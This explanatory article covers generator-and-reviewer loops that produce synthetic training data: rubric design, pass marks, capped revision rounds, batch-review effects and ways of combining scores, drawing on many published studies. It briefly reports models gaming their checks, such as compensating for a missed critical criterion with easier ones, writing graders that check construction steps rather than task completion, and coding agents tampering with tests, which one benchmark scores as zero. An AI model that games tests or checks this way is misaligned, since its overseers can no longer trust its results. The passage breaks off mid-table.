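# Generator and reviewer loops for making synthetic training data: rubrics, pass marks and capped revision

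## What is a generator and reviewer loop, and why build one?

A generator and reviewer loop is a method of producing training data for language models. One model, the generator, writes a candidate example, and another, the reviewer, scores it against a written list of criteria called the rubric. A candidate that scores at or above a set level, the pass mark, enters the dataset. A candidate that falls short goes back to the generator, usually with comments, and the generator revises it for another review. Each revision and the review that follows it make up a round. Most designs cap the number of rounds per candidate so that the system doesn't keep spending money on a draft that is unlikely to pass.

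### The basic pieces

Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, defines synthetic data as any training data that comes at least partly from another AI model. This includes arithmetic problems that a large model writes to teach a small one, and human questions paired with a model's answers. Synthetic datasets have grown quickly. Stanford Alpaca, from 2023, held 52,000 prompts and about ten million tokens (the word fragments that models read). OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, held 1.2 million prompts and about ten billion tokens.

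Developers train models on such data in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair a prompt with the answer they want and adjust the model to make that answer more likely. For example, the prompt might be "Translate 'good morning' into French" and the answer "Bonjour". Errors in the data matter because the model would learn a wrong answer, such as "Bonne nuit", just as readily.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, usually several times, without an answer to copy. A grader gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics, the grader can be ordinary software. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes how the model puts its final answer in a box and a program compares it with a reference answer. A training example for reinforcement learning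 consists of a task and a way of grading it, and either can be faulty.

Ordinary code can't tell whether a business report is good, so developers often use a language model as a judge. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Its rubric contains hard rules, such as exactly five distinct artefacts, and softer principles, such as language that stimulates curiosity. A judge can use a rubric during training to assign rewards to a model's attempts. In a generator and reviewer loop, the reviewer applies a rubric to the training examples before training starts.

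Much of the appeal of using a model as the reviewer is that it costs less than a person. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs between $1 and $10 or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that model labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased. Scattered human mistakes partly cancel out, while a model with a blind spot repeats the same mistake throughout the data.

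### The problem the loop addresses

Some training examples are very slow to make by hand. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built practice tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They report that an expert needs hours to write each one, because it needs an instruction, a working software environment and a grading script that are all consistent with each other. A model can write thousands of these tasks, but many of the drafts are bad, and nobody has time to read them all.

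Failure rates are high even in published work. For *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), an expert checked 200 machine-written examples that had already been through automatic filters. Of the instructions, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable, and only 54% of the examples were sound in every part. Models have improved a lot since then, but developers now ask them to write harder tasks. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), another project on computer-use tasks, reports an acceptance rate of 53%.

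Drafts can also be correct but useless for training. A generator tends to repeat itself, so Beam's developers varied the tone and level of detail they asked for to prevent what they call diversity collapse. A model also learns nothing from a problem it already solves every time. Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) found in *Autodata* that most of the computer science questions they generated with plain prompts were too easy for the model they meant to teach.

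### Four designs that get confused

Suppose a model writes a physics question asking how fast a ball is moving when it lands after falling from a roof 20 metres high. The reference answer is 19.8 metres per second, which is right if gravity accelerates the ball at 9.8 metres per second squared. A solver who rounds that acceleration to 10 gets 20 metres per second, and a strict grader marks the solver wrong. Beam's developers ran into this problem when correct reasoning earned or lost reward depending on the precision the model used for a constant.

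Filtering either keeps the question unchanged or drops it. *Mastering the Craft of Data Synthesis for CodeLLMs* (Chen, Arthur and colleagues, 2024) places filtering third in a four-step pipeline, after collecting seed material and synthesizing examples, and before a final evaluation. The filter can apply fixed rules, run the code or ask a language model. Filtering takes little compute and cannot introduce new mistakes, but here it would throw away a decent question that only needs another half a sentence.

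A single review-and-rewrite pass revises a question once, for example by adding "take gravity as 9.8 and answer to one decimal place". Beam's pipeline for questions from science forums works this way. A model reads each question with its reference answer and either rewrites the question so that the reference becomes the only correct answer, or flags it as unfixable. The pass doesn't check whether the rewrite worked, so the developers then test each new question by having a model attempt it several times.

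In a capped loop, the rewritten question returns to the reviewer, which may now flag that it never says to ignore air resistance and send it back again. The loop ends when the question passes or the rounds run out, although real systems often stop for other reasons too. *DataEvolver* (2026), which applies the design to images, also stops when scores plateau, when the item should be abandoned, or when there is no safe change left to try.

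In the fourth design, self-revision, a single model writes the question, criticises it and rewrites it. This is the simplest design to build, but a model that overlooked the missing constant while writing may well overlook it again while checking. Reviewers can be separate from the generator to different degrees. A reviewer may be the same model under different instructions, a model that sees different information, or a model from another developer. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for making training data, offers "generate and filter" and "generate, filter and recover failures" as distinct recipes, and its example of the second names a separate judge model to avoid having a model judge its own work too leniently.

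### From Self-Instruct to AgentInstruct

*Self-Instruct*, from December 2022, is the best-known early case of filtering. Wang and colleagues wrote 175 tasks by hand and showed them to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, eight at a time as examples, asking it for more. A new instruction joined the pool only if its word overlap with every existing instruction was below 0.7 on a standard measure. Other rules removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, which the model could not handle, and examples whose output repeated the input. About 52,000 instructions remained. Rules like these catch repetition and malformed text but can't detect wrong answers, hence the 54%. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on the results raised its score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, so flawed data can still teach a model a lot, at least if the model could barely follow instructions to begin with.

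In the same month, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described a method of critique and revision meant to make Anthropic's assistant less harmful without collecting human labels of harm. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. In their example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then appended an instruction to identify what was harmful in that reply, and the model wrote that it invaded the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Next they asked for a rewrite, and the model produced a reply that advised against the idea. Finally, they paired the rewritten reply with the original request. This pair had the same form as the original exchange, so they could repeat the procedure on it.

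The researchers ran the critique and rewrite four times on each of 182,831 prompts, each time steering both with one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, the "constitution". This stage had no score or pass mark. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four steps, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

Two of their observations still hold up. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones helped less visibly. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions still improved on the originals, and for large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference to the harmlessness scores. So some of the benefit seems to have come from a second attempt with the principle in view, regardless of the critique's quality. Anthropic still uses a constitution, though as Lambert notes, the techniques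 around it have changed substantially.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) turned self-revision into a general method. A single model writes a draft, then goes through up to four rounds of feedback and revision, in which it can see its earlier drafts and comments. The researchers asked for specific, actionable feedback. For instance, given a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the model pointed out that the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the answer directly, then rewrote the program to use it. The researchers wanted to improve answers for users, not produce training data, and the method improved results by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks.

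Mathematics was the exception. Gains there ranged from 0 to 0.2 points because ChatGPT's feedback in 94% of cases was that everything looked good. The gain rose above 5 points when an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, so the model could correct some errors that it could not detect itself.

*AgentInstruct* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2024) splits the work between agents. In its refinement stage, a "suggester" proposes changes to a draft and an "editor" makes them. For a reading question about uric acid and heart disease, one suggestion was to add a wrong option that appears to strengthen the argument but has no bearing on cause and effect. The aim was mostly to make questions harder, whereas the loops described above mostly repair defects. The whole system covered 17 skills and produced 25 million pairs of prompts and responses. A Mistral-7B model trained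 on them beat Mistral's own instruction-tuned version by 54% on a test of school mathematics. Because this compares two complete training recipes, it doesn't show how much the suggesters and editors contributed.

### The design in 2026

Beam is a recent example of the capped loop at a working laboratory. To create office tasks for reinforcement learning, an authoring agent receives a real professional document and builds a complete assignment around it: a manager's instruction, reference files, model deliverables and a weighted rubric for grading attempts. Each submission then goes through eight automatic checks, and a judge assesses it on nine criteria, including difficulty and whether the task makes professional sense. The agent gets feedback on each criterion and up to ten rounds of revision. Reflection used the same method for command-line tasks and gave up on any task that had not passed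 after ten rounds.

Because the author and judge models came from the same family, the developers had a judge from a different family vote three times on each accepted task, checking for five classes of defect. It kept only about 42% of the tasks. The second judge may have been too strict in places, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes no human check of the rejected tasks, but the figure shows that another competent judge can find many tasks that passed the loop unfit for training.

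*CUA-Gym* splits the work between two agents. The Generator builds two versions of a computer environment, one at the start of a task and one with the task complete. The Discriminator writes a program to score success without seeing the Generator's scripts, and the two agents continue until the program can tell the environments apart. Wang and colleagues explain that when one agent does both jobs, its program tends to check for the steps used to build the environment rather than whether the task was done. The program does part of the job that a rubric does in other loops. The finished set holds 32,112 tasks, and training on a sample of it raised one open model's score on a standard test of computer use from 54.5% to 62.1%, and a larger model's from 62.2% to 72.6%. Both comparisons are with the same models before this training, so they show that the data is useful but not how useful it would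 have been without the loop.

*Agent World Model in the Wild* gives more direct evidence that checking itself helps. It removed one quality gate at a time, generated new data and trained the same small model on each version. Each removal lowered scores by 2.6 to 9.3 points on average.

### Why checking can be easier than writing

All of this assumes that a model can recognise a good example more reliably than it can write one. This is plausible because a writer has to search through a vast number of possible texts, while a checker only has to judge one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any checker can serve as a writer if it proposes candidates and tests each in turn, so the difference between the two is the computation needed for the search.

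*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes several versions of this gap. Some puzzles take a lot of computation to solve but little to verify. In questions of taste, a reader can admire Shakespeare without being able to write like him. With facts, a model may correctly confirm that Paris is the capital of France but fail to name the capital when asked. When eight open models were taught invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, they consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it.

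On harder material, the evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step, and all three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would agree with the human annotators on exactly the share it had written correctly. Beating that share proves that the model can spot some errors, which is a low bar for a reviewer. Davidson and colleagues subtract this baseline in their own measure, so if one candidate in ten is wrong, a useful checker has to be right more than 90% of the time.

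Sometimes writing is easier than reviewing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) observes that writing gets easier as the number of acceptable answers grows, because the writer needs only one of them. Its example uses graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. It is easy to draw two graphs with different structures by giving one an extra point, but much harder to decide whether two arbitrary graphs have the same structure. Similarly, a generator free to choose any physics question can pick a safe one, while the reviewer has to judge every question it receives, including borderline ones.

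Where no exact check exists, the reviewer's score is an estimate. *Rubric Curriculum RL* states that selecting by this score raises the expected quality of the data but does not guarantee that any single item is correct. A reviewer's knowledge can also go out of date. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer in their own writing but still confirmed the old answer as well as the new one. A reviewer with this problem would pass a quiz question that names last year's champion as readily as one that names this year's.

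## How does one item move through the loop?

Before the loop starts, a developer writes the generator's instructions and the rubric, and sets the pass mark and the cap. Each item then goes through the same steps:

1. The generator writes a draft.
2. The reviewer scores the draft against the rubric and comments on its faults.
3. Ordinary code compares the score with the pass mark. If the score is high enough, the item enters the dataset and the process ends.
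4. If the score is too low and the item has rounds left, the code sends the comments to the generator, which writes a new version. The process returns to step 2.
5. If the item has no rounds left, the code applies a rule that the developer chose in advance, such as dropping the item.

With a cap of three rounds, an item can go through four versions and four reviews, because the first draft comes before round one. *ToolLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts this way, allowing one draft and three retries. Wang and colleagues count the first draft of a CUA-Gym task as round one, so the same cap would allow only two revisions.

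### A worked example

Suppose a small model adds up every number in a word problem, including irrelevant ones. A developer asks for new training problems that each contain one irrelevant number. The reviewer scores each problem from 1 to 10 on how well it follows this instruction, how useful it would be in training, and how well it matches the format of the existing problems. A problem passes if its average score is at least 7.

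The generator's first draft reads, "Mia buys 4 notebooks at £3 each and 2 pens at £1 each. How much does she spend?" Its answer, £14, is correct. But the draft has no irrelevant number, so the reviewer scores it 2, 5 and 9, an average of 5.3, and comments, "All four numbers are needed for the answer. Add one that isn't."

The generator changes the opening to "Mia, who is 11, buys 4 notebooks". The answer is still £14, but a model that adds in every number would now get £25. The reviewer scores the new version 9, 8 and 9, and the item passes after one round. Without the comment, the generator would have had to guess what was wrong with the first draft.

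### PaDA-Agent

PaDA-Agent, a system built at Amazon, uses these three criteria and this pass mark. *Learning from Generalization Patterns* (Song, Razdan and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which is designed to improve a small model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, by writing training examples that target the model's weaknesses.

The researchers first fine-tune the small model and test it on questions kept out of training. A much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, diagnoses 50 of the wrong answers, and a clustering algorithm sorts the diagnoses into two to ten groups. For each group, the larger model writes a strategy, such as generating multiple-choice questions about particular scientific concepts. It then applies the strategies to existing training examples to produce new ones, and writes others to correct mistakes the small model makes on its training data. The new examples increase the size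 of the training set by half. The researchers retrain the small model on everything and can then repeat the cycle.

The reviewer is Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers chose a model from a different developer than the generator's to avoid "self-enhancement bias", a model's tendency to overrate its own writing. It reviews the new examples in batches. A batch that scores below 7 goes back to the generator with comments, up to three times.

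The paper is inconsistent about the scoring. In the main description, the system averages three scores, one per criterion, but under the printed prompt, Haiku gives each example a single rating. The prompt defines ratings from 7 to 10 as "High quality, minor or no improvements needed", so the pass mark is the lowest rating in that range. Song and colleagues don't explain how the ratings of individual examples become a batch score, or what happens to a batch that fails all four reviews. One passage implies that only passing data enter the training set, but the pseudocode has no step that removes a failed batch.

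The table gives the small model's test scores, in per cent, when the researchers started from 1,000 real training examples. The last column shows the scores for the better of two rival methods of generating the same amount of extra data.

| Test | Fine-tuning alone | With PaDA-Agent | Better rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 52.6 | 54.6 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 28.3 | 30.3 | 27.5 |
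| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 24.2 | 51.2 | 47.4 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 60.4 | 63.6 | 63.2 |

Song and colleagues report an average relative gain of 32% over fine-tuning alone. Most of it comes from HellaSwag, where the score more than doubled. Scores on the other three tests rose by about 5% on average. HellaSwag offers four possible continuations, so the starting score of 24.2% is no better than guessing, and much of the gain there may come from the model learning to do the task at all.

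These scores are for the whole system. To measure the reviewer's contribution, the researchers removed the reviewer and trained the model again. The HellaSwag score fell from 39.0 to 37.5 and the ARC score from 52.6 to 52.3. The full system's 39.0 on HellaSwag is far below the 51.2 in the table, so the setup evidently differed. Removing the strategies lowered the HellaSwag score more, by 3.8 points. Removing the examples based on training mistakes lowered the HellaSwag score by 2.7 points and the ARC score by 1.8.

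The researchers generally used tests of 500 questions, where 1.5 points is seven or eight questions and chance alone can easily move a score by two points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the reviewer helped. The researchers also removed reviewing and revision together, so the experiment couldn't have shown which mattered.

### One item or a batch?

Batch review can mean accepting or rejecting several items as a group, or putting several items in one prompt. PaDA-Agent does both. Group decisions can let weak items through. If the pass mark applied to a batch's average score, Mia's first draft, which scored 5.3, would pass in a batch with two problems that scored 9.

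Putting many items in one prompt saves money because the model processes the instructions only once, but the items can affect each other's verdicts. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave five small open models (4 to 9 billion parameters) 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25, then shuffled the items into new batches. On two tasks, spotting harmful comments and grading short answers, 11% to 22% of the decisions changed. Trivial changes, such as rewording the instruction, had much less effect. One model marked a correct biology answer as correct when grading it alone, but as only partly correct in two of three random batches.

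Overall agreement with human labels barely changed, so a developer who checks only average accuracy would miss the problem. Models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6% to 15% of their decisions, so larger reviewers may reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. On an easier task, predicting star ratings from reviews, fewer than 4% of decisions changed. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one at a time and storing the model's processing of the shared instructions, which recovers most of the savings. In a generator and reviewer loop, the ambiguous items are those near the pass mark, where a small shift in the score changes the outcome.

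### Edit the draft or start again?

After a failed review, the generator can edit its draft or write a new one from the original instructions. *CuratorKIT* makes a narrow edit by finding the lowest-scoring criterion, giving the generator the judge's note on that weakness, and asking for one rewrite to fix it. PaDA-Agent falls between the two approaches because its generator receives the comments on the previous batch but not the batch itself.

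Editing a draft can preserve its faults as well as its strengths. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested this with small models on 378 programming tasks, allowing up to eight retries. Some models saw their failed program and its test results, while others got only the original task again. With 1.5 billion parameters, models that got only the task solved 74.9% of tasks, compared with 68.8% for those that saw their failed program. With 7 billion, the results were 82.0% and 81.0% respectively, which was not a statistically significant difference.

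Verma attributes this to anchoring. Models that saw a failed program produced a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts. The penalty for editing was largest for the models with the worst first attempts, so a strong generator should lose little by it. PaDA-Agent shows the comments without the failed draft, which might avoid some of the anchoring, but Verma didn't test this.

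Revising failed examples and dropping them have to be compared with the same number of attempts, and developers' own tests often don't do this. Zeng and colleagues built examples that teach a model to call software tools, with separate checks on the choice of functions, the user's request and the finished calls. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 82.14% on a standard test before training. It scored 86.40% after training on the revised data, 82.56% when the team dropped failed examples instead of revising them, and 79.97% with no checking or revision.

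This is good evidence that revising can beat discarding. However, the revising version got up to three extra attempts at every stage, while the discarding version got none. The discarding version also presumably ended up with less data. Giving it fresh attempts might have produced some of the same gain.

### Who does the rewriting?

Most loops send a failed draft back to the model that wrote it, but models differ greatly in how well they act on comments. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, measured this by replacing the reviewer with a program that correctly reports every remaining fault, for example that a text is 12 words too long and lacks a required phrase. Each model could revise its draft up to eight times.

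On the word-count task, two models revised the same drafts, written by GLM-4 9B. Llama 3.1 8B fixed 85.4% of them, while GLM-4 9B fixed only 8.3% of its own. The strongest model in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 99.8% of the time across all tasks, so the choice of reviser matters most for developers who use small models to save money. They should test how well a model both writes and revises.

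*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that models revising another model's answers tend to pull them towards the answer they would have given themselves. This helps if the revising model is stronger than the first, but does harm otherwise. A reviewer that rewrites the draft also grades its own text in the next round, which introduces the bias that Amazon's researchers separated the roles to avoid.

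A developer can reserve a stronger model for items that a weaker one fails to fix. In *CasualSynth*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) give a model a list of facts, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, and ask it to write a realistic document that contains them all. A program then extracts the facts from the document and compares them with the list. In one setup, a model with 8 billion parameters makes the first three attempts, and only unusual cases that still fail go to a model with 70 billion. This cut use of the larger model by a factor of about 11, and 4.8% of items still failed.

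### How much history should the generator see?

By the third round, the prompt can contain only the latest comments or every earlier draft and comment. The system in *Design and evaluation of an agentic workflow for crisis-related synthetic tweet datasets* (Delos Reyes, Douglas and Kitamoto, 2026) keeps all the drafts and comments. It writes tweets about earthquakes to test software that maps damage, rather than to train it. Each tweet has to mention a given place and convey a given level of damage, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe).

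The generator is a very small model, Gemma 3 1B, and three automatic checks take the place of a model reviewer. The first searches the tweet for the place name. The second estimates the damage level from the most similar real tweets, and the third rejects tweets that overlap too much with those already accepted. If a tweet fails any check, the system adds the tweet and an error message to the prompt, below those from earlier rounds. After three rounds, the system had accepted about 20% to 50% of the tweets, depending on the earthquake.

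An example from Delos Reyes and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. The target was San Francisco with no damage, and the first tweet described a tremor downtown and ended with "#SanFrancisco". A person would probably have accepted it, but it failed because the check required the name with a space. The second tweet wrote the name correctly but described the city as "crumbling", and the third mentioned significant cracks. The fourth mentioned cracks again and was too similar to accepted tweets. By then the prompt contained two failed tweets about damage, which may have encouraged another. Acceptance rose with each round, but the researchers didn't test a version without the accumulated history, so the rise could come from the extra attempts alone.

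The main reason to keep a history is to stop a new fix from undoing an old one. The *ToolLoop* prompt lists the faults from all earlier attempts and tells the generator not to reintroduce them. The prompt also lets the generator reject a comment if it can prove that the comment contradicts the tool's specification, which gives some protection against reviewer mistakes.

Experiments on whether to keep the conversation history have had mixed results. In *In-Place Feedback* (2025), a full history helped models preserve the correct parts of an answer but made some models worse at reasoning beyond what the feedback stated. Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier conversation but kept the current draft and its feedback. This changed how often models stopped repeating an old draft, but it didn't reliably raise the final success rate.

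### What happens when the rounds run out?

The simplest rule is to drop the item. Zeng and colleagues dropped 280 examples and kept 11,024. Of those they dropped, 192 had repeatedly failed only the model's check of their meaning, and most of the rest had failed fixed rules. *UniToolCall* (2026), which also produces examples of tool use, leaves the whole tool out of the synthetic data if three retries don't yield a valid example for it.

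Dropping failures can distort the dataset because unusual items fail more often. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a person with a high income who spends little. A model may write that the person spends a lot, the more common pattern. In their tests on patient-monitoring data, a 70-billion-parameter model succeeded at the first attempt on 82% of typical cases but only 18% of atypical ones.

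Suppose a developer plans 1,000 records, of which 100 are atypical. With one attempt each, about 738 typical records and 18 atypical ones would pass, so the atypical share would fall from 10% to 2.4%. With ten attempts, Cheng and colleagues' success rates rise to 99% for typical records and 88% for atypical ones, which would raise the atypical share to 9%. Some distortion remains, so Cheng and colleagues log every failure to let users see which kinds of case are missing.

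A second option is to keep the best version. *3DCodeVerse* (2026), which generates 3D scenes by writing code, scores each round's result and chooses among them. If the top two scores are within 0.03, it can use a judge that reads images to compare the two versions directly. The runner-up wins only if the judge picks it regardless of which version is shown first. This rule suits a system that must deliver something for every request, and it protects against a last revision that made things worse. In a training set, though, it would admit items below the pass mark.

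The third option is to send the item to a person, which requires a record of how each item left the loop. *CROP* (2026) keeps such a record. Its generator rewrites mathematics problems in two ways, once with the same meaning and once with one condition changed, and a critic checks the results. Of 17,398 problems, 16,148 passed in the first round and 446 passed after repair. Another 143 were complete but marked as needing review, 18 were incomplete, and the rest never reached the generator. Only the items that passed went into training. With these labels, a developer can send the 143 doubtful items to an expert, or check whether the 446 repaired items are as good as those that passed in the first round.

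People can help fix many faulty items, including some that a model reviewer has passed. *KLEAR* (2026), a project that builds test questions in Korean, had human annotators examine 301 questions that met every criterion applied by a model. They found defects in 49, and revision under human guidance fixed 35 of these. The researchers discarded the other 14, including 8 in which the revision had introduced a new fault. Items revised under human guidance therefore need another review too.

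## How do rubric scores become a verdict?

An item's score depends on the rubric's criteria and on the formula that combines the judgements into one number, so two developers using the same reviewer can reach opposite verdicts on the same draft.

### Writing the rubric

Rubrics contain broad dimensions, such as clarity, that the reviewer scores on a scale, or narrow criteria that a draft either meets or doesn't. A scale needs a description of each score, or one reviewer's 3 will be another's 4. *EduAlign* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the scores from 0 to 5 for answers to school students. For personalisation, a 5 means the guidance is closely tailored to the student's profile and goals. A 3 means it is somewhat tailored but misses important needs, and a 0 means it contradicts the profile or relies on stereotypes.

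Gaps in a rubric matter as much as vague wording. The rubric for Mia's shopping problem covered the instruction, usefulness in training and format, but had no criterion for a correct answer. A reviewer that applied it literally could pass a problem with a wrong answer key.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) set out four rules for a rubric criterion in *Rubricon*, a system that writes rubrics automatically. Each criterion should state clearly what counts as a pass, test only one requirement, make sense without outside information, and not refer to other criteria. "The problem is well written and uses its numbers properly" breaks the first two rules, while "The problem contains exactly one number that the answer doesn't need" follows all four.

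Rubricon also tests each criterion on five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one, judging each answer three times. If the strong model's answers pass in 12 of 15 judgements (80%) and the weak model's in 3 of 9 (33%), the criterion separates the two models well. Rubricon removes a criterion if the weak model's pass rate is more than ten percentage points higher than the strong model's.

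A criterion that every draft passes can't help rank the drafts. *MetaCurate* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to improve filters for training data, and flags criteria whose scores barely vary. In a generator and reviewer loop, though, such a criterion may be worth keeping if it catches a rare but serious fault, such as including a real person's medical details.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, asked a model to write criteria that separate good answers from bad and get consistent verdicts from different judges. These instructions improved both properties only slightly. Choosing criteria by how they performed on six sample answers worked better, but 17.84% of the chosen criteria no longer fitted the task. Checking the criteria's meaning before choosing among them removed the misfits and kept most of the improvement. Even then, the rubrics'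 accuracy at picking the better of two answers rose by less than two percentage points over the plain method.

### Yes or no, or a scale?

Models agree with people more often on yes/no questions than on finer grades. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of systems that write research reports, compared model and human verdicts on its criteria. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes/no verdicts, but 0.53 to 0.57 when graders could also give partial credit. Some of that drop is expected, because three options leave more room to disagree than two. In a loop, yes/no verdicts also give the generator a list of failed criteria to fix.

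Yes-or-no grading loses detail, particularly if the whole item gets a single grade. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tests coding agents, found that four of the models it tested earned full marks on 1.0% to 3.8% of their attempts. A pass/fail grade would have made the four look almost identical, so the test adds up weighted criteria instead. A loop can do the same and use the total to tell a draft with one fault from a draft with six.

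When developers want a scale, a longer one isn't necessarily better. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that models and people agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10, although the pattern varied between tasks. Many loops still use a ten-point scale, including PaDA-Agent's.

The six scores from a six-dimension rubric also aren't independent. Studies of human graders describe a halo effect, in which a general impression of the work influences every score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in twelve models that graded essays, by testing how strongly each model's scores on different traits correlated after controlling for the essay's overall quality. Individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The average was 0.26, well above the most discerning group of human graders in the comparison and about level with the less discerning ones.

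One remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main method for that reason. But a rubric with ten criteria then needs ten calls to the reviewer instead of one.

### Combining the scores

Suppose the generator writes the problem about 11-year-old Mia's notebooks and pens but gives the answer as £25 instead of £14. It has added her age to the bill, which is the mistake the developer wants to train away. The reviewer gives this problem 2 for correctness, 9 for following the instruction, 10 for clarity and 9 for format. A second problem has a correct answer but an untidy layout, and it scores 8, 8, 8 and 6. Both problems average 7.5.

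| Rule | Wrong answer (2, 9, 10, 9) | Untidy layout (8, 8, 8, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 7 | 7.5, passes | 7.5, passes |
| Weighted mean of at least 7, with correctness counted twice | 6.4, fails | 7.6, passes |
| Every dimension at least 7 | Fails on correctness | Fails on format |
| Every dimension at least 5, and mean of at least 7 | Fails on correctness | 7.5, passes |
| Mean of at least 7, but a wrong answer caps the total at 4 | 4, fails | 7.5, passes |

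In a plain mean, high scores offset low ones, so a problem that would teach the wrong lesson passes. Requiring at least 7 on every dimension rejects that problem, but it also rejects the untidy one, which needs only a quick repair.

A weighted mean multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights. Rubricon gives critical criteria a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. Weighting rejects the wrong answer here, but a long rubric can dilute the effect. If correctness has a weight of 5 and a score of 2, thirteen other criteria with a weight of 1 and a score of 9 bring the average back above 7. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as a weakness in reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to compensate for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. The paper instead groups related criteria and gives credit only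 if the whole group passes.

The every-dimension rule has the opposite problem of rejecting too many good items. If a reviewer correctly passes a good item on each dimension 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the item has an 81% chance of passing all four dimensions. With ten dimensions, the chance falls to 60%. The halo effect makes the drop smaller because mistakes tend to occur on the same items, but each added dimension still makes the rule stricter, even if the pass mark stays the same.

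Many developers therefore set a low minimum for each dimension and a higher minimum for the mean. *MedGUIDE* (2025), a set of test questions on clinical decisions, required each of ten ratings to be above 2 and their average to be above 3. *3DCodeFactory* (2026), which produces training data for models that write 3D scenes as code, scores each attempt from 0 to 1 on several measures. It first drops any attempt that scores below 0.50 on any measure, then any with an average below 0.60. After a third stage of selection, 5,045 of 13,312 attempts remained.

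Other rules treat some criteria as more important than others. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and defines an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives an answer zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and counts the remaining criteria only if the answer passes this check. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, an attempt scores zero if it tampers with the software's own tests, regardless of the quality of the rest of the work.

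The exact choice of weights may not matter much. Qian and colleagues kept the criteria fixed and compared four ways of weighting them. For each of two judge models, accuracy at picking the better of two answers varied by less than two percentage points.

That experiment tested only weighted averages, not minimums or caps, which treat a single bad score very differently. Two rules with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different items, so a developer choosing between them should look at the items on which they disagree.

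### GRA: a panel of small reviewers

When several models review an example, their scores must also be combined. *A Strategic Coordination Framework of Small LLMs Matches Large LLMs* (Gao, Pei and colleagues, 2025) introduces GRA, short for Generator, Reviewer and Adjudicator. The system uses five open models from different developers, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each new example, it picks one model at random to write an instruction and a response. Other models then review the example, and a model that neither wrote nor reviewed it settles disputes.

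The reviewers first answer yes or no to whether the instruction is reasonable, whether it is complete and whether it is clear. A single "no" from any reviewer is enough to reject it. With three reviewers, a sound instruction therefore needs nine "yes" answers to pass. If each "yes" were 95% likely and independent of the others, only 63% of sound instructions would pass.

Each reviewer then scores the response for correctness, clarity, completeness, relevance, coherence and ethicality. The paper gives the scale as 0 to 10, although its printed prompt asks for 1 to 10. The system averages each reviewer's six scores and takes the mean of those averages. It also calculates their standard deviation, which measures how far the reviewers are from agreeing. There are three outcomes:

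- If the mean is below 8, the system rejects the example.
- If the mean is at least 8 and the standard deviation is at most 1.5, the example passes.
- If the mean is at least 8 but the standard deviation is above 1.5, the adjudicator reads the reviews and scores the response again. The example passes only if the new average is at least 8.

GRA filters out rejected examples instead of revising them. The reviewers' comments go to the adjudicator, not the generator. A final step removes examples that are too similar to others in the dataset.

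Gao and colleagues show one disputed case, in which the task is to add up every number up to 100 that is a multiple of both 3 and 5. Those numbers are 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90, which add up to 315, but the response gives 90. Three reviewers scored the response as follows.

| Reviewer | Correctness | Clarity | Completeness | Relevance | Coherence | Ethicality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
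| 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.83 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.67 |
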